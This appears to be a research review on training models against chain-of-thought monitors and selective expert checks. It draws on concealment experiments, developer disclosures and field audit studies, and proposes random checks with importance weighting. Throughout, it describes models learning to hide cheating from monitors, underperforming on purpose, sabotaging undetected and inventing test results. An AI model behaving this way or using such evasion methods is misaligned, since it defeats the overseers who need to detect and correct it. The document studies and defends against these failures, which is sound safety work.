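The monitors in the previous section read a policy's answers or its activations. Developers also monitor the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. OpenAI, for example, uses reinforcement learning to train its o-series models to reason this way. A model that plans to cheat on a task may write the plan down, where a monitor can catch it. Developers value this highly because, as the essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains, serious subversion would probably take many steps of reasoning, and current models seem unable to do much of that without writing it out.

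Feedback on the chain of thought resembles risk-targeted feedback because it covers only part of what the model produces. The monitor penalises problems it finds in the reasoning, while the final answer is rewarded as usual. According to later papers, OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising visible intent to cheat can stop the model from showing that intent without stopping the cheating.

### Concealment beyond the training tasks

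Researchers have since tested whether concealment learned on some tasks carries over to others. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions with leaked information, such as a user's mistaken belief or a wrong score from a grader. They told the models to ignore the leak but rewarded whichever answer it favoured. A second model read either the reasoning or the summary meant for the user, and reduced the reward if that text revealed the cheating.

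There were four tasks of this kind. The researchers trained the models on three at a time, mixed with 800 ordinary exam questions, and tested them on the fourth. They also tested the models on medical questions in which agreeing with the user's false belief could cause harm.

With the penalty on the reasoning, the models cheated almost as often as possible on the training tasks, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. The same happened on the held-out task and the medical questions. However, the published graphs show the clearest of four runs, so they are evidence that concealment can carry over, but not of how often. Transfer was weaker when the researchers removed the formatting that had marked the leaked information during training, and in the larger model it then appeared on only two of the four held-out tasks.

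If safe-sounding wording carries over in the same way, a policy could learn it on the subjects experts check most and use it on subjects they never check. If a developer later extended the checks to those subjects, the selection rule would be less accurate there from the start.

#### Feedback on answers that changes the reasoning

Concealment also appeared in the reasoning when the penalty applied only to the summary. Drori and colleagues (ICLR 2026) had already found that feedback on outputs alone can change the reasoning on the training tasks. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls this "feedback spillover" and gives two explanations. Answers that mention cheating tend to follow reasoning that mentions it, so penalising those answers also makes that reasoning rarer. The same weights also produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a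 habit learned in the answer can spread to the reasoning.

Spillover would matter if the selection rule used the model's reasoning to choose which claims experts check. If a model writes "I am not sure of this figure" while planning a report, that is a good reason to send the claim to an expert. But if experts find many of these claims wrong, training may teach the model to stop writing down its doubts while still making the errors, even though no expert judged the reasoning. This is only a prediction, because the spillover experiments used models that cheated on purpose-built questions, and a model that is unsure of a fact may behave differently.

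### Rewards in conflict

The Qwen models had no honest way to earn the full reward. Let H be the reward for the cheating answer, G the reward for the honest one, and k the penalty when the monitor sees the cheating. The options are then worth:

cheating openly: H − k

cheating without showing it: H

answering honestly: G

Because H was greater than G, hidden cheating earned the most reward however large the penalty was. If the monitor still caught hidden cheating with probability q, honesty would earn more once q exceeded (H − G)/k. With H = 1, G = 0 and k = 2, the monitor would have to catch more than half of the hidden cases after the policy had adapted.

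In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (abstract reproduced in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*), Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a general account of how training affects the monitoring of a model's reasoning. They split the reward into a term that depends on the final output and a term that depends on the chain of thought, and before training they classify the two terms as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. They predict that aligned terms make the reasoning easier to monitor, conflicting terms make it harder, and orthogonal terms have no effect on how easy it is to monitor. In their experiments, training with conflicting terms did make the reasoning harder to monitor. They also found conflicting terms difficult to optimise, so a policy may fail to learn concealment even when concealment would increase its reward.

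The essay tentatively applies the distinction to two common penalties. A penalty for unreadable reasoning is probably orthogonal to most rewards for answers, because a model can usually solve a task just as well in plain language, but penalizing signs of reward hacking conflicts with any reward the hack still earns.

For a research report, the same expert checks could fall into any of the three classes, depending on the rest of the reward. Suppose the policy lacks a figure. If an inexpensive judge scores an invented number higher than an admission that the figure is missing, its reward conflicts with the experts' verdicts. If the judge can look the figure up, the two agree. If it scores only grammar, they are roughly independent. A developer could therefore estimate the risk of evasion before training by working out how much reward an undetected error would receive.

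### The case for training against monitors

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who points out that all training rewards some proxy for good behaviour. Developers already train on judgements of a model's answers, and those judgements are imperfect too. He thinks experiments should be used to determine which proxies are safe, and that a blanket ban on a promising method would be premature.

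Bronson Schoen replies that a developer needs a detector that played no part in training. If training on answers goes wrong, the developer can still look at the reasoning, and then at the model's activations. After training on the activations, an absence of bad signs may only mean that the model has learned to hide them there too. Nanda answers that activations offer many possible detectors, and that one may keep working after another has failed. He worries more about regularly retraining a probe during training than about using a frozen one, because a developer who has used a frozen probe can probably still train a fresh one afterward.

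In *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, Anthropic found a limit to concealment when it trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden flaws into code without alerting a monitor. When training used a monitor on only the code or only the reasoning, reasoning helped the model evade that monitor. When training used both, reasoning no longer helped the model get more flaws through without alerting the reasoning monitor. This is evidence that two different monitors are hard to evade together. Because Anthropic trained the model to insert the flaws, it isn't evidence that training against the monitors made the model honest. The result comes from a single model that is now several generations old.

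*The Obfuscation Atlas*, another study the essay describes, found that combining a strong probe penalty with strong KL regularization produced honest policies, much as high recall did in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

In the original OpenAI experiment, the monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its actions or code edits, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect on the reasoning. Josh Levy argues that this made concealment the easiest way to avoid the penalty. If the monitor had also had access to the actions, honest work might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places. His point favours expert checks, because an expert examines the claim itself and not just the model's account of it, but it does not help with claims that the selection rule does not select.

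#### Conditions for doing it safely

The essay's own position, offered as a best guess, is that developers should train on some monitors, provided the monitors are strong and fail in different ways, and some are kept out of training for evaluation. When a monitor finds misbehaviour, the developer should look for a targeted remedy, such as closing the loophole or training the model on a principle that rules the behaviour out. Subtracting reward for each detected case is more likely to teach the model misbehaviour that is hard to detect.

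The essay also retells Matt MacDermott's example of why it helps to keep a test out of training. Suppose 90% of a developer's ideas for training produce misaligned models, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains against the test and models can easily learn to circumvent it, they all pass and only 10% are aligned. If the developer instead discards every model that fails, aligned models that pass make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all models trained, and misaligned models that pass make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, so half of the models kept are aligned.

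This is expensive because only 18% of models pass, which means training between five and six for each one that does. The test would also lose some of its value if the developer kept adjusting the method until a model passed. Still, it would put far less pressure on the models than a penalty on every output.

### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to keep the chain of thought out of the reward, but both have accidentally exposed it to the reward function. In December, Anthropic (2025) amended its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's testing, to clarify that it had still avoided training on the chain of thought. In April, it reported in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that an error had exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes.

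Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, lists related cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether to avoid it. Redwood Research regards the errors as a sign of inadequate procedures but does not think they are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's. It suspects that Anthropic's models do not clearly separate reasoning from output, so ordinary training on outputs affects both.

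Another simple safeguard would be to inspect 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8% of inputs exposed the error, the chance of missing it would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. If only 0.01% did, the chance would be about 99%.

Using a detection system it had built, OpenAI later found that automatic graders had access to the chain of thought in part of its own training, including about 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI compared graders with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measurable difference in the rewards they gave. The model's score on a monitorability test also stayed fairly constant over the affected training.

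Redwood Research, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, judges that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about rare effects. If a model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalized it only in those, that would be about 15 trajectories per million overall (the review's own figure is ten times as high). Training could remove those mentions without changing the monitorability score. Redwood puts the chance that the exposure suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying content at perhaps 3%.

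Whether a weak signal matters depends on how much training there is. The tests could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed the graders' verdicts 1% of the time. If training used ten trillion tokens (a guess in the review), a 1% change rate in 1.5% of trajectories could affect up to 1.5 billion tokens. In OpenAI's experiments, larger amounts of exposure did not change several properties of the reasoning, but OpenAI did not test whether exposure changed rare admissions of misaligned goals.

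Google DeepMind has studied how rewards affect reasoning but has said less publicly about its own training. When an outside researcher compared the companies' statements after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Google DeepMind had not said whether it trained against the chain of thought.

#### Models that have become harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning.

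The system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for control over its reasoning text, up from 16.1% for Sol.

These results do not show that training against a monitor caused the change. Greater general ability could also give a model more control over its reasoning. Astra also reportedly has a new architecture that repeats some of its internal computation. Experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried about the precedent, but did not necessarily blame the architecture for making Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

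OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Like a drop in the number of errors that experts find, the lower count could reflect lower recall. If the monitor's recall is half as high on Astra as on Sol, Astra may behave no better than Sol. However, OpenAI's other alignment tests point to a real improvement, and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that told the model to evade.

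Anthropic reports a similar but weaker trend in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions about the content of its reasoning better than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. The company treats this as "weak evidence" that the model is harder to monitor.

The system card also gives some idea of how much seeing a model's reasoning helps a monitor. In SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that instructs a model to complete a harmful side task without raising suspicion, Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected in about 25% of attempts when the monitor could not see its reasoning and in 16 to 17% when it could, a reduction of about a third. Anthropic used the most effective instructions it found for each condition, so these results are weak evidence of how the model behaves unprompted.

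A model can also leave things out of its reasoning without being told to. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of Mythos Preview's transcripts, tools for reading activations indicated that the model suspected it was being tested, although it had written nothing about it.

### How far the parallel with checked segments goes

An error in a segment not selected for human feedback can keep its reward, just as hidden cheating can. The comparison is closest when an error earns more reward than the truth, as the leaked answers did for the Qwen models and undetected lies did in Cundy and Gleave's experiments. If unchecked claims count as correct, new errors earn the policy no extra reward, so the near-maximal cheating in the Qwen experiments is a poor guide to how many errors it would make.

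The parallel with chain-of-thought monitoring is also weaker when an expert checks each flagged claim before any penalty. The monitor there penalises the revealing text itself, so a policy gains whenever it leaves that text out. With an expert check, leaving out an expression of doubt avoids a penalty only when the expert would have rejected the claim.

Concealment may also lose more reward when the checked text is what the reader receives. Readers do not normally judge a chain of thought, so a policy can change it freely as long as the answer still earns its reward. In a report, vague claims that avoid selection may score badly for detail or usefulness, but only if the reward measures those qualities. When the Qwen models had a penalty on their summaries, they kept cheating and kept it out of the text meant for the user. Apart from that penalty, the reward for a summary depended only on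 its length and format, so hiding the cheating did not lower it.

Factual errors are easier to conceal than complex plans in one respect, because a model can invent a date or a citation without reasoning in writing. Concealment seems to be less common when the bad behaviour requires written reasoning, which a monitor can read. The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes a coding session in which an early version could not run code but claimed that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The activation-reading tool indicated that the model was inventing the result, but the sentence read like an ordinary report of a test. A selection rule based only on wording could easily miss such a claim, though one that also used activations might catch it.

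## Field evidence from people and firms under targeted audits

Tax authorities, environmental regulators and aid programmes also check only part of what they oversee. In several studies of how people and firms respond to these audits, economists had a separate measure of behaviour, such as satellite readings or undercover shoppers, so they could distinguish those who had started to comply from those who had only learned to avoid the audit. These studies involve real inspectors and real penalties, whereas most of the training experiments relied on simulated labellers or automatic monitors. But people learn from different information than a model's policy does, and they have other reasons to comply.

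### When to announce a check

Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, asks when police should tell drivers where they are posted. Suppose the police can watch ten of 40 roads, a driver gains 1 from speeding, and the fine is F. If the locations are secret, the expected fine is F/4 on every road, so secrecy stops all speeding when F is above 4 and none when F is below 4. If the police announce the locations, speeding stops on the ten watched roads as long as F is above 1, and continues on the other 30. Announcement is therefore better when police are few and fines are low, and secrecy is better otherwise. Lazear applies the same logic to schools, arguing that children who find learning hard learn more when they know what is on the exam.

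If experts can check ten of 40 claims, weak penalties might likewise deter more errors when the experts always check the same ten kinds of claim. But a policy can reword a claim so that a rule based on wording does not select it, whereas a driver cannot make a watched road look unwatched. Lazear's argument is therefore more relevant to rules that select claims by subject, such as drug doses.

Employers can also keep the criteria secret. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a worker with two tasks who alone knows which is easier and is tempted to neglect the harder one. Suppose, for example, that the employer pays 2 per hour for one task and nothing for the other, without saying which. A worker who spends ten hours on the easy task earns either 20 or nothing, while one who spends five hours on each earns 10 for certain. Both choices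 earn 10 on average, so a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to divide the time evenly. But opaque schemes expose workers to more risk.

### Triggers that people know or control

Spain's tax authority has a special unit for large taxpayers, with more auditors per firm than the rest of the authority. The unit selects firms by the annual revenue they report, and monitors those above €6 million. Tax rates are the same on both sides of this threshold. The threshold did not change between 1995 and 2007, so firms had years to learn where it was.

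Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, analysed accounts from those years for more than 80% of registered businesses with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. An unusually large number reported revenue just below the line. The average reduction in reported revenue was about €94,000, or 1.6%, but between €276,000 and €520,000 among firms that adjusted their figures to stay below the line.

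The researchers had no outside measure of true revenue, so they used reported costs to judge whether the firms had really shrunk. If productive firms had simply produced less to stay below the line, materials and wages would both have been a smaller share of revenue just below it than just above. Wages were, but materials were a larger share. This suggests that firms below the line were exaggerating their materials to reduce profit and value-added taxes, and concealing wages to avoid payroll tax. The evidence is indirect, but hard to explain by lower production alone.

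Closer monitoring seemed to work on the firms that remained subject to it. Firms above the threshold reported average profit margins of about 6%, compared with about 5% for firms below it, and the gap extended well beyond the firms closest to the threshold. The policy thus led some firms to report more honestly and others to avoid scrutiny, as one would expect from a selection rule with a threshold.

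Firms were more likely to stay below the threshold if they sold mainly to other businesses, because those sales leave a paper trail that makes an auditor more effective. A policy would have a similar incentive, since it gains the most from escaping selection when an expert would have recognised the error, and nothing when the expert would have missed it.

#### When avoiding an audit requires better behaviour

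An Italian programme used the opposite kind of threshold, telling small firms and self-employed people that their risk of an audit would drop if they reported revenue above a certain amount, which differed from case to case. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2021), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, studied more than 26 million files from the programme, covering 2007 to 2016, and found that reported revenue clustered on the low-risk side of the thresholds. They estimate that disclosing the thresholds could increase compliance compared with keeping them secret. Disclosure could also let some taxpayers who would have reported more to be safe stop at the threshold, so the estimated net benefit depends on a statistical model of what taxpayers would have reported if the thresholds had been secret.

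The Spanish firms reduced their chance of closer monitoring by reporting less, while the Italian firms did so by reporting more. A developer could try to follow the Italian pattern by designing a selection rule under which the easiest way to lower a claim's risk score is to improve the claim. For example, a rule that skips claims with a source would encourage a policy to cite sources. It would also encourage the policy to invent sources unless something checks that each source exists and supports the claim.

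Another approach is to base decisions on behaviour that is hard to fake. In an experiment in Kenya, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, researchers gave participants weekly challenges through a smartphone app. Some challenges used an ordinary decision rule, and others used a rule designed to resist manipulation by accounting for how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. The researchers also varied how much of the rule participants could see. The resistant rules outperformed the ordinary ones. Wording is probably among the easiest features for a policy to change.

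#### A public calendar for air monitoring

In the United States, state and local governments face penalties if the air in their counties contains too many fine particles. To save money, many monitoring sites take a sample only every sixth day, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes before the year begins. The date therefore determines when these sites sample, regardless of how polluted a place is likely to be.

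Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used morning satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. There was no such gap around sites that sample every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly follow the same calendar but measure pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on what would have been monitored days. The usual response was therefore to cut pollution briefly for the monitor, with little sign of shifting it to other days.

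The gap exceeded 7% after months in which particle levels were above the annual standard, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Local governments may have helped coordinate the cuts. They were about 10% more likely on monitoring days to issue public warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy.

If pollution at ground level followed the satellite readings, a monitor that sampled every sixth day would have understated average pollution by about 1.3% overall, but by about 5.5% after a bad month, when a violation was most likely. Average recall could hide a similar problem in a selection rule if the policy evades mainly on subjects where it makes many errors.

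In 2025, the EPA's Office of the Inspector General also reported higher pollution when monitors were not running. According to the news site Oil and Gas Watch, soot rose by about 4% when daily monitors were down and by 9% at sites that sample every third day. The 9% figure conflicts with the results of Zou, who found almost no gap at such sites. The Inspector General adds that the analyses "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site". Under-reporting can show up in the averages even when nobody can prove intent in a single case, and the same is true of a trained policy.

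### Predictable and unpredictable visits

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) tested how much it matters whether people can predict an inspection. Each September, Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular but overfished species. In 2015, the fisheries service agreed to send inspectors to 83 of 106 groups of market vendors, each of which rotates through several markets a week. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Some groups were visited on the same days every week, while others got the same number of visits on varying days. Vendors had to learn the pattern from experience.

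To measure sales independently of the inspectors, 29 trained shoppers posed as customers and tried to buy hake, even from stalls that had none on display. Openly displayed fresh hake became 17.8 percentage points less common under enforcement than in control markets. When the researchers also counted hidden and supposedly frozen fish, the reduction was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant.

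Some vendors kept hake in a cooler at the back. Others put it on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban, an explanation that made inspectors much less likely to fine them. Many of these vendors admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake under enforcement used one of these tricks, and after four visits virtually all of them did.

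The timing of visits made a large difference:

| Type of enforcement | Change in share of stalls selling any hake, compared with control markets (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Predictable days | −6.0 |
| Unpredictable days | −19.2 |
| Twice a week | −7.0 |
| Once a week | −16.2 |

The difference between predictable and unpredictable days is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036), but chance could explain the difference between one and two visits a week (p = 0.28). Vendors with fixed visits seem to have kept selling at the markets that inspectors did not visit, though the evidence for this is weaker because the fisheries service chose which markets to visit within each group. The shoppers could not ask about total quantities, so the results show how many stalls sold hake but not how much they sold.

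#### How more visits can teach evasion

In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, θ is the chance of a visit and g the chance that a hidden fish escapes the inspector. A vendor who hides the fish therefore has a chance of a fine of

θ·(1 − g)

This product corresponds to the selection rule's recall combined with the expert's ability to recognise an error. Each visit discourages sales because vendors come to expect more visits, but vendors also learn where inspectors fail to look, which raises g.

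The researchers illustrate the model with a fine of 18, a cost of hiding of 0.1 and a maximum g of 0.7. If selling hake is worth 1, a vendor will sell openly only when the expected chance of a visit is below about 5.6%. A vendor who has fully learned to hide the fish will tolerate a chance of up to 16.7%, three times as much. In their simulations, frequent visits reduce sales faster at first, then do worse for a while as vendors learn to hide, and do better again once vendors have finished learning. The experiment lasted only a month, which was too short to confirm the last stage.

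Varying the days prevents vendors from learning when a visit will happen, but they can still hide the fish during the visit. Random selection of claims would have the same limitation. A policy could no longer predict which errors an expert will examine, but it could still learn to write errors that experts fail to recognise, as the programs in the study by Wen and colleagues suggest.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also tested a campaign that told consumers about the ban. It reduced sales of any hake by about 13 points, though this estimate is also imprecise, and vendors who faced only the campaign did not hide or "freeze" their fish. The campaign made illegal sales less profitable, while inspections were meant to make them riskier. The equivalent in model training would be to lower the reward for undetected errors, for example by using a better judge for the claims that experts do not check,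 so that the policy would gain less from avoiding expert review.

### Shifts to what the auditor misses

When every case is audited, people cannot avoid selection, but they can still look for something auditors do not examine. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. In some villages, officials knew in advance that the chance of a government audit had risen from 4% to 100%. Independent engineers then estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken compared their estimates with the official accounts.

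Missing spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary from a poverty research centre. The improvement was real, because villages put more materials into the roads. But village elites also gave more jobs to family members, a form of favouritism that was harder to detect through audits. Almost a fifth of the spending still went missing although everyone expected an audit, so complete coverage did not make the checks fully effective.

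The added audits may also have weakened villagers' own oversight. Building on the same experiment, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, found that encouraging villagers to take part in monitoring reduced missing spending only in villages without an audit. They argue that people put less effort into watching a project when there is an effective official check. Readers of an AI-written report might similarly pay less attention to its unchecked claims if they know that experts have checked others.

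A tax case from Ecuador shows that firms can adjust closely to what a check covers. The tax authority contacted firms whose reported revenue differed from its own information. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute, firms told the size of the discrepancy raised their reported revenue by almost exactly that amount, while firms not told the size adjusted much less. But Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak note that the firms also raised their reported costs to match, so their total tax hardly changed.

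If the authority had counted only corrected revenue, it would have seen a success. The same could happen if a developer gives a policy detailed verdicts on individual claims. The policy may correct the kind of error that experts found and regain the lost reward where the experts do not look.

### The case for targeting

The strongest field evidence for choosing targets comes from Indian factories. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator whose inspectors normally decide which plants to visit. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. For a random group of plants, the researchers doubled the inspection rate and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

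The extra inspections increased compliance only slightly, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to poor targeting. Plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and to be cited for a violation. But in the 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, with emissions several times the limit. They also estimated that the average inspection cost a plant in the treatment group about half as much as one in the control group, because random visits reached fewer extreme polluters. Anyone judging the programme by the number of citations would have thought it much more successful than it was.

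Duflo and colleagues estimate, using a model fitted to the experiment, that the inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would. If this ratio held for every inspection, replacing a quarter of them with random ones would lose one sixth of the reduction. The loss could well be smaller, because the tenth visit to the same plant probably achieves less than the first.

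This advantage is also more convincing than a detector's accuracy before training, because plants had already had time to adapt to the regulator's discretion, which was its normal practice. Targeting still helped, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution. A plausible reason is that a plant could not easily seem clean while emitting far more than the limit, so the surest way to attract fewer inspections was to pollute less. The regulator's judgement may also have been harder to game than a fixed formula, since a plant could not know exactly what would prompt an inspection.

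The Indian and Chilean results are compatible. In India, targeted inspections used information about which plants were likely to be dirty and random inspections did not, so the result shows the benefit of knowing where to look. In Chile, both schedules had the same number of visits and neither used information about which vendors were likely to be selling hake, so the result shows the disadvantage of predictable visits. A risk score for claims is usually informative but also predictable, so its value depends on how much of that information remains useful once the policy adapts.

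In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, it is also sometimes better to concentrate checks. Inspectors with enough capacity to deter sales in two markets at once do best in the long run by dividing their visits equally, but those with less capacity do better to stop sales in one market than to visit both too rarely to stop sales in either. The same reasoning applies in Lazear's example, and it supports concentrating expert checks on the subjects where errors would do the most harm when the budget is too small to deter errors everywhere.

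### From audited people to trained policies

The people in these studies learned about audits from a published calendar, a stable threshold, an official announcement or a handful of visits. A policy may have none of these sources, but it can receive a very large number of rewards. Suppose one phrasing lowers the chance that the experts find a particular error from 75% to 25%, while three other errors in the report keep a 75% chance. The experts will then find, on average, half an error fewer in reports with that phrasing. The number they find also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 per report, but about 24 reports with the phrasing and 24 without it are enough to make the difference twice its standard error.

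A firm that files one tax return a year would need decades to gather that much evidence from its own returns, whereas the policy in Wong, Engels and Nanda's experiments produced 256 outputs in every training step. Learning from human checks would be harder than this comparison suggests, because experts can judge far fewer reports and the reports will differ in many other ways. But a reward model trained on the experts' verdicts could supply the missing repetitions by scoring many more reports.

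Secrecy therefore protects a selection rule much less against a policy than against people. Cundy and Gleave's policies never saw the detector's scores, yet some of them still learned to give answers that it missed. Random selection, unlike a secret rule, has no hidden pattern for a policy to learn from its rewards. The vendors in Chile faced visits on random days, so that experiment supports randomness but provides little evidence about how well a fixed, secret rule would work.

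Uncertain criteria should also have less effect on a policy than on a worker. In the model of Ederer and colleagues, uncertain criteria reduce gaming because the worker dislikes risk. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so it gives a policy no similar incentive to divide effort evenly between tasks with uncertain payoffs.

Evasion also has drawbacks for people and firms that it does not have for a policy. A firm risks fines, prosecution and damage to its reputation. In Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez's model, hiding revenue is costly even if nobody discovers it, because the firm may have to keep a second set of accounts or turn away customers who pay by card. The Chilean vendors lost the chance to attract customers when they kept hake out of sight. For a policy, the only drawbacks of a safer-sounding phrase are a possible KL penalty and a possible loss of reward for style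 or usefulness. In this respect, the field studies probably underestimate how readily a policy would evade.

Other differences have the opposite effect. Tax evaders usually know what they are hiding, but a policy may be unable to tell its false claims from its true ones, so it would struggle to keep only the false ones from being selected. But this also limits how much the policy can improve. A vendor can comply by not selling hake, whereas a policy cannot correct a date it does not know and can only leave it out or express doubt.

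The small effects in some of the field studies offer little reassurance about models. The 1.6% gap in American air pollution is an average over hundreds of counties, many of which had no reason to respond, whereas a policy is a single learner that can apply the same habit to all its outputs. Cundy and Gleave's policies also changed abruptly from mostly honest to mostly deceptive as the detector's recall fell. None of the field studies measured how behaviour changes with recall in this way, so they cannot show where a similar shift would occur for checked claims.

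The lesson that carries over best is the need for a measure that the audited party cannot distort through its choices about the audit. The air monitors missed pollution that the satellite detected, and the Chilean shoppers bought fish that vendors had hidden from inspectors. In both cases, the official check alone would have overstated compliance. The field studies also suggest that a drop in errors found will sometimes reflect both improvement and evasion. In Chile and Indonesia, audits reduced the harmful behaviour but also pushed some of it out of the auditors' sight.

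## Random checks beside the risk rule: correcting the reward and measuring evasion

A developer can send some segments to experts at random, regardless of risk score, to get a measure that does not depend on the selection rule. The developer can use the experts' verdicts to correct the reward so that evading the rule no longer raises it, and to check whether a drop in errors found means the model is making fewer errors or has become better at hiding them.

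### Dividing the penalty by the chance of a check

Importance weighting divides each penalty by the probability s that the segment would be selected. If e is the chance that a segment is wrong and c the penalty for an error, then

expected penalty = e·s·(c/s) = c·e

A small change in the policy now changes the expected penalty by c·de, without the term c·e·ds that rewarded evasion. If an error is worded so that experts check it only one time in 20, the penalty is 20c when they do.

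The same method solves the problem of what an unchecked segment should earn. Let it earn u, and let a checked segment earn

u + (v − u)/s

where v is a for a correct segment and −c for a wrong one. The average is v for every choice of u, so u affects only the noise. Setting u = a is sensible when most segments are correct, because a correct segment then earns a whether or not anyone checks it.

Importance weighting cannot correct for errors where s is zero, because the experts never see them. A rule that always picks the ten highest scores has s = 1 for those ten claims and s = 0 for the other 30. The weighting therefore needs a random floor, a minimum selection probability for every segment. In the 40-claim report, the experts could check the six highest-scoring claims and four drawn at random from the other 34. Each of those 34 would have a selection probability of 4/34, or about 0.12,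 and an error found among them would count 8.5 times. The floor also has to cover statements that the extraction step leaves out and claims that the system labels unverifiable, or errors can move there.

Random checks without the weights leave most of the incentive in place. Wording a wrong claim so that it falls below the top six would reduce its average penalty from c to 0.12c.

### Noise, caps and rare large penalties

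The main cost of importance weighting is noise. A penalty of 1 on a wrong segment becomes a penalty of 1/s with probability s, and nothing otherwise. Its variance is

(1 − s)/s

which is 1 at s = 0.5 and 19 at s = 0.05. Estimating the average penalty with a standard error of 0.5 takes four samples at s = 0.5 and 76 at s = 0.05.

Suppose the policy words all four errors in the report so that none ranks in the top six. The four random checks miss all of them 59% of the time, and the report then gets no penalty. Otherwise the penalty is 8.5c or a multiple of that. The average penalty is 4c, the same as if all four errors ranked in the top six, but training needs many such reports for the average to have its effect.

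Developers often cap large weights to reduce this noise. A cap of 5 cuts the variance at s = 0.05 from 19 to about 1.2, but it also cuts the expected penalty for an error there to 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, a quarter of the proper amount. Below s = 0.2 the expected penalty is 5s, so it falls with the selection probability, which restores the incentive to evade the selection rule. A minimum selection probability of 0.2 would make the cap unnecessary, but it would use eight of the ten checks.

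Training experiments suggest that very rare checks work badly even when the average penalty is right. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on an imperfect reward model and audited a random share of its responses with two larger reward models, which stood in for true quality. When audits were rarer, the fine was larger, so that the audit probability times the fine stayed the same. Other AI models then compared the trained model's responses with those from before training. The trained model won 66.6% of comparisons without audits, 67.2% with audits of 2% of responses and a fine of 50, and 71.4% with audits of 20% and a fine of 5.

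Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to a few heavily fined responses dominating each update. With more frequent audits, training also used more of the better reward, although audits of 5% without a fine added only 1.4 points.

### How GRPO's normalisation can undo the correction

Many versions of GRPO subtract the group's average reward from each reward to get the advantage, then divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division interferes with importance weighting.

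Suppose eight versions of a report contain the same error and would otherwise earn equal rewards, and an expert happens to check the error in one of them. If its wording has a selection probability of 0.1, the penalty is 10c, and if the probability is 0.02, the penalty is 50c. But normalised advantages stay the same when every difference in a group grows by the same factor, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) sets out. The penalised version therefore gets an advantage of −2.47 in both cases, and the other seven get +0.35 each. Dividing the penalty by the selection probability has no effect here. Experts check the first wording five times as often, so it gets the negative advantage five times as often, and training again favours the wording that evades selection.

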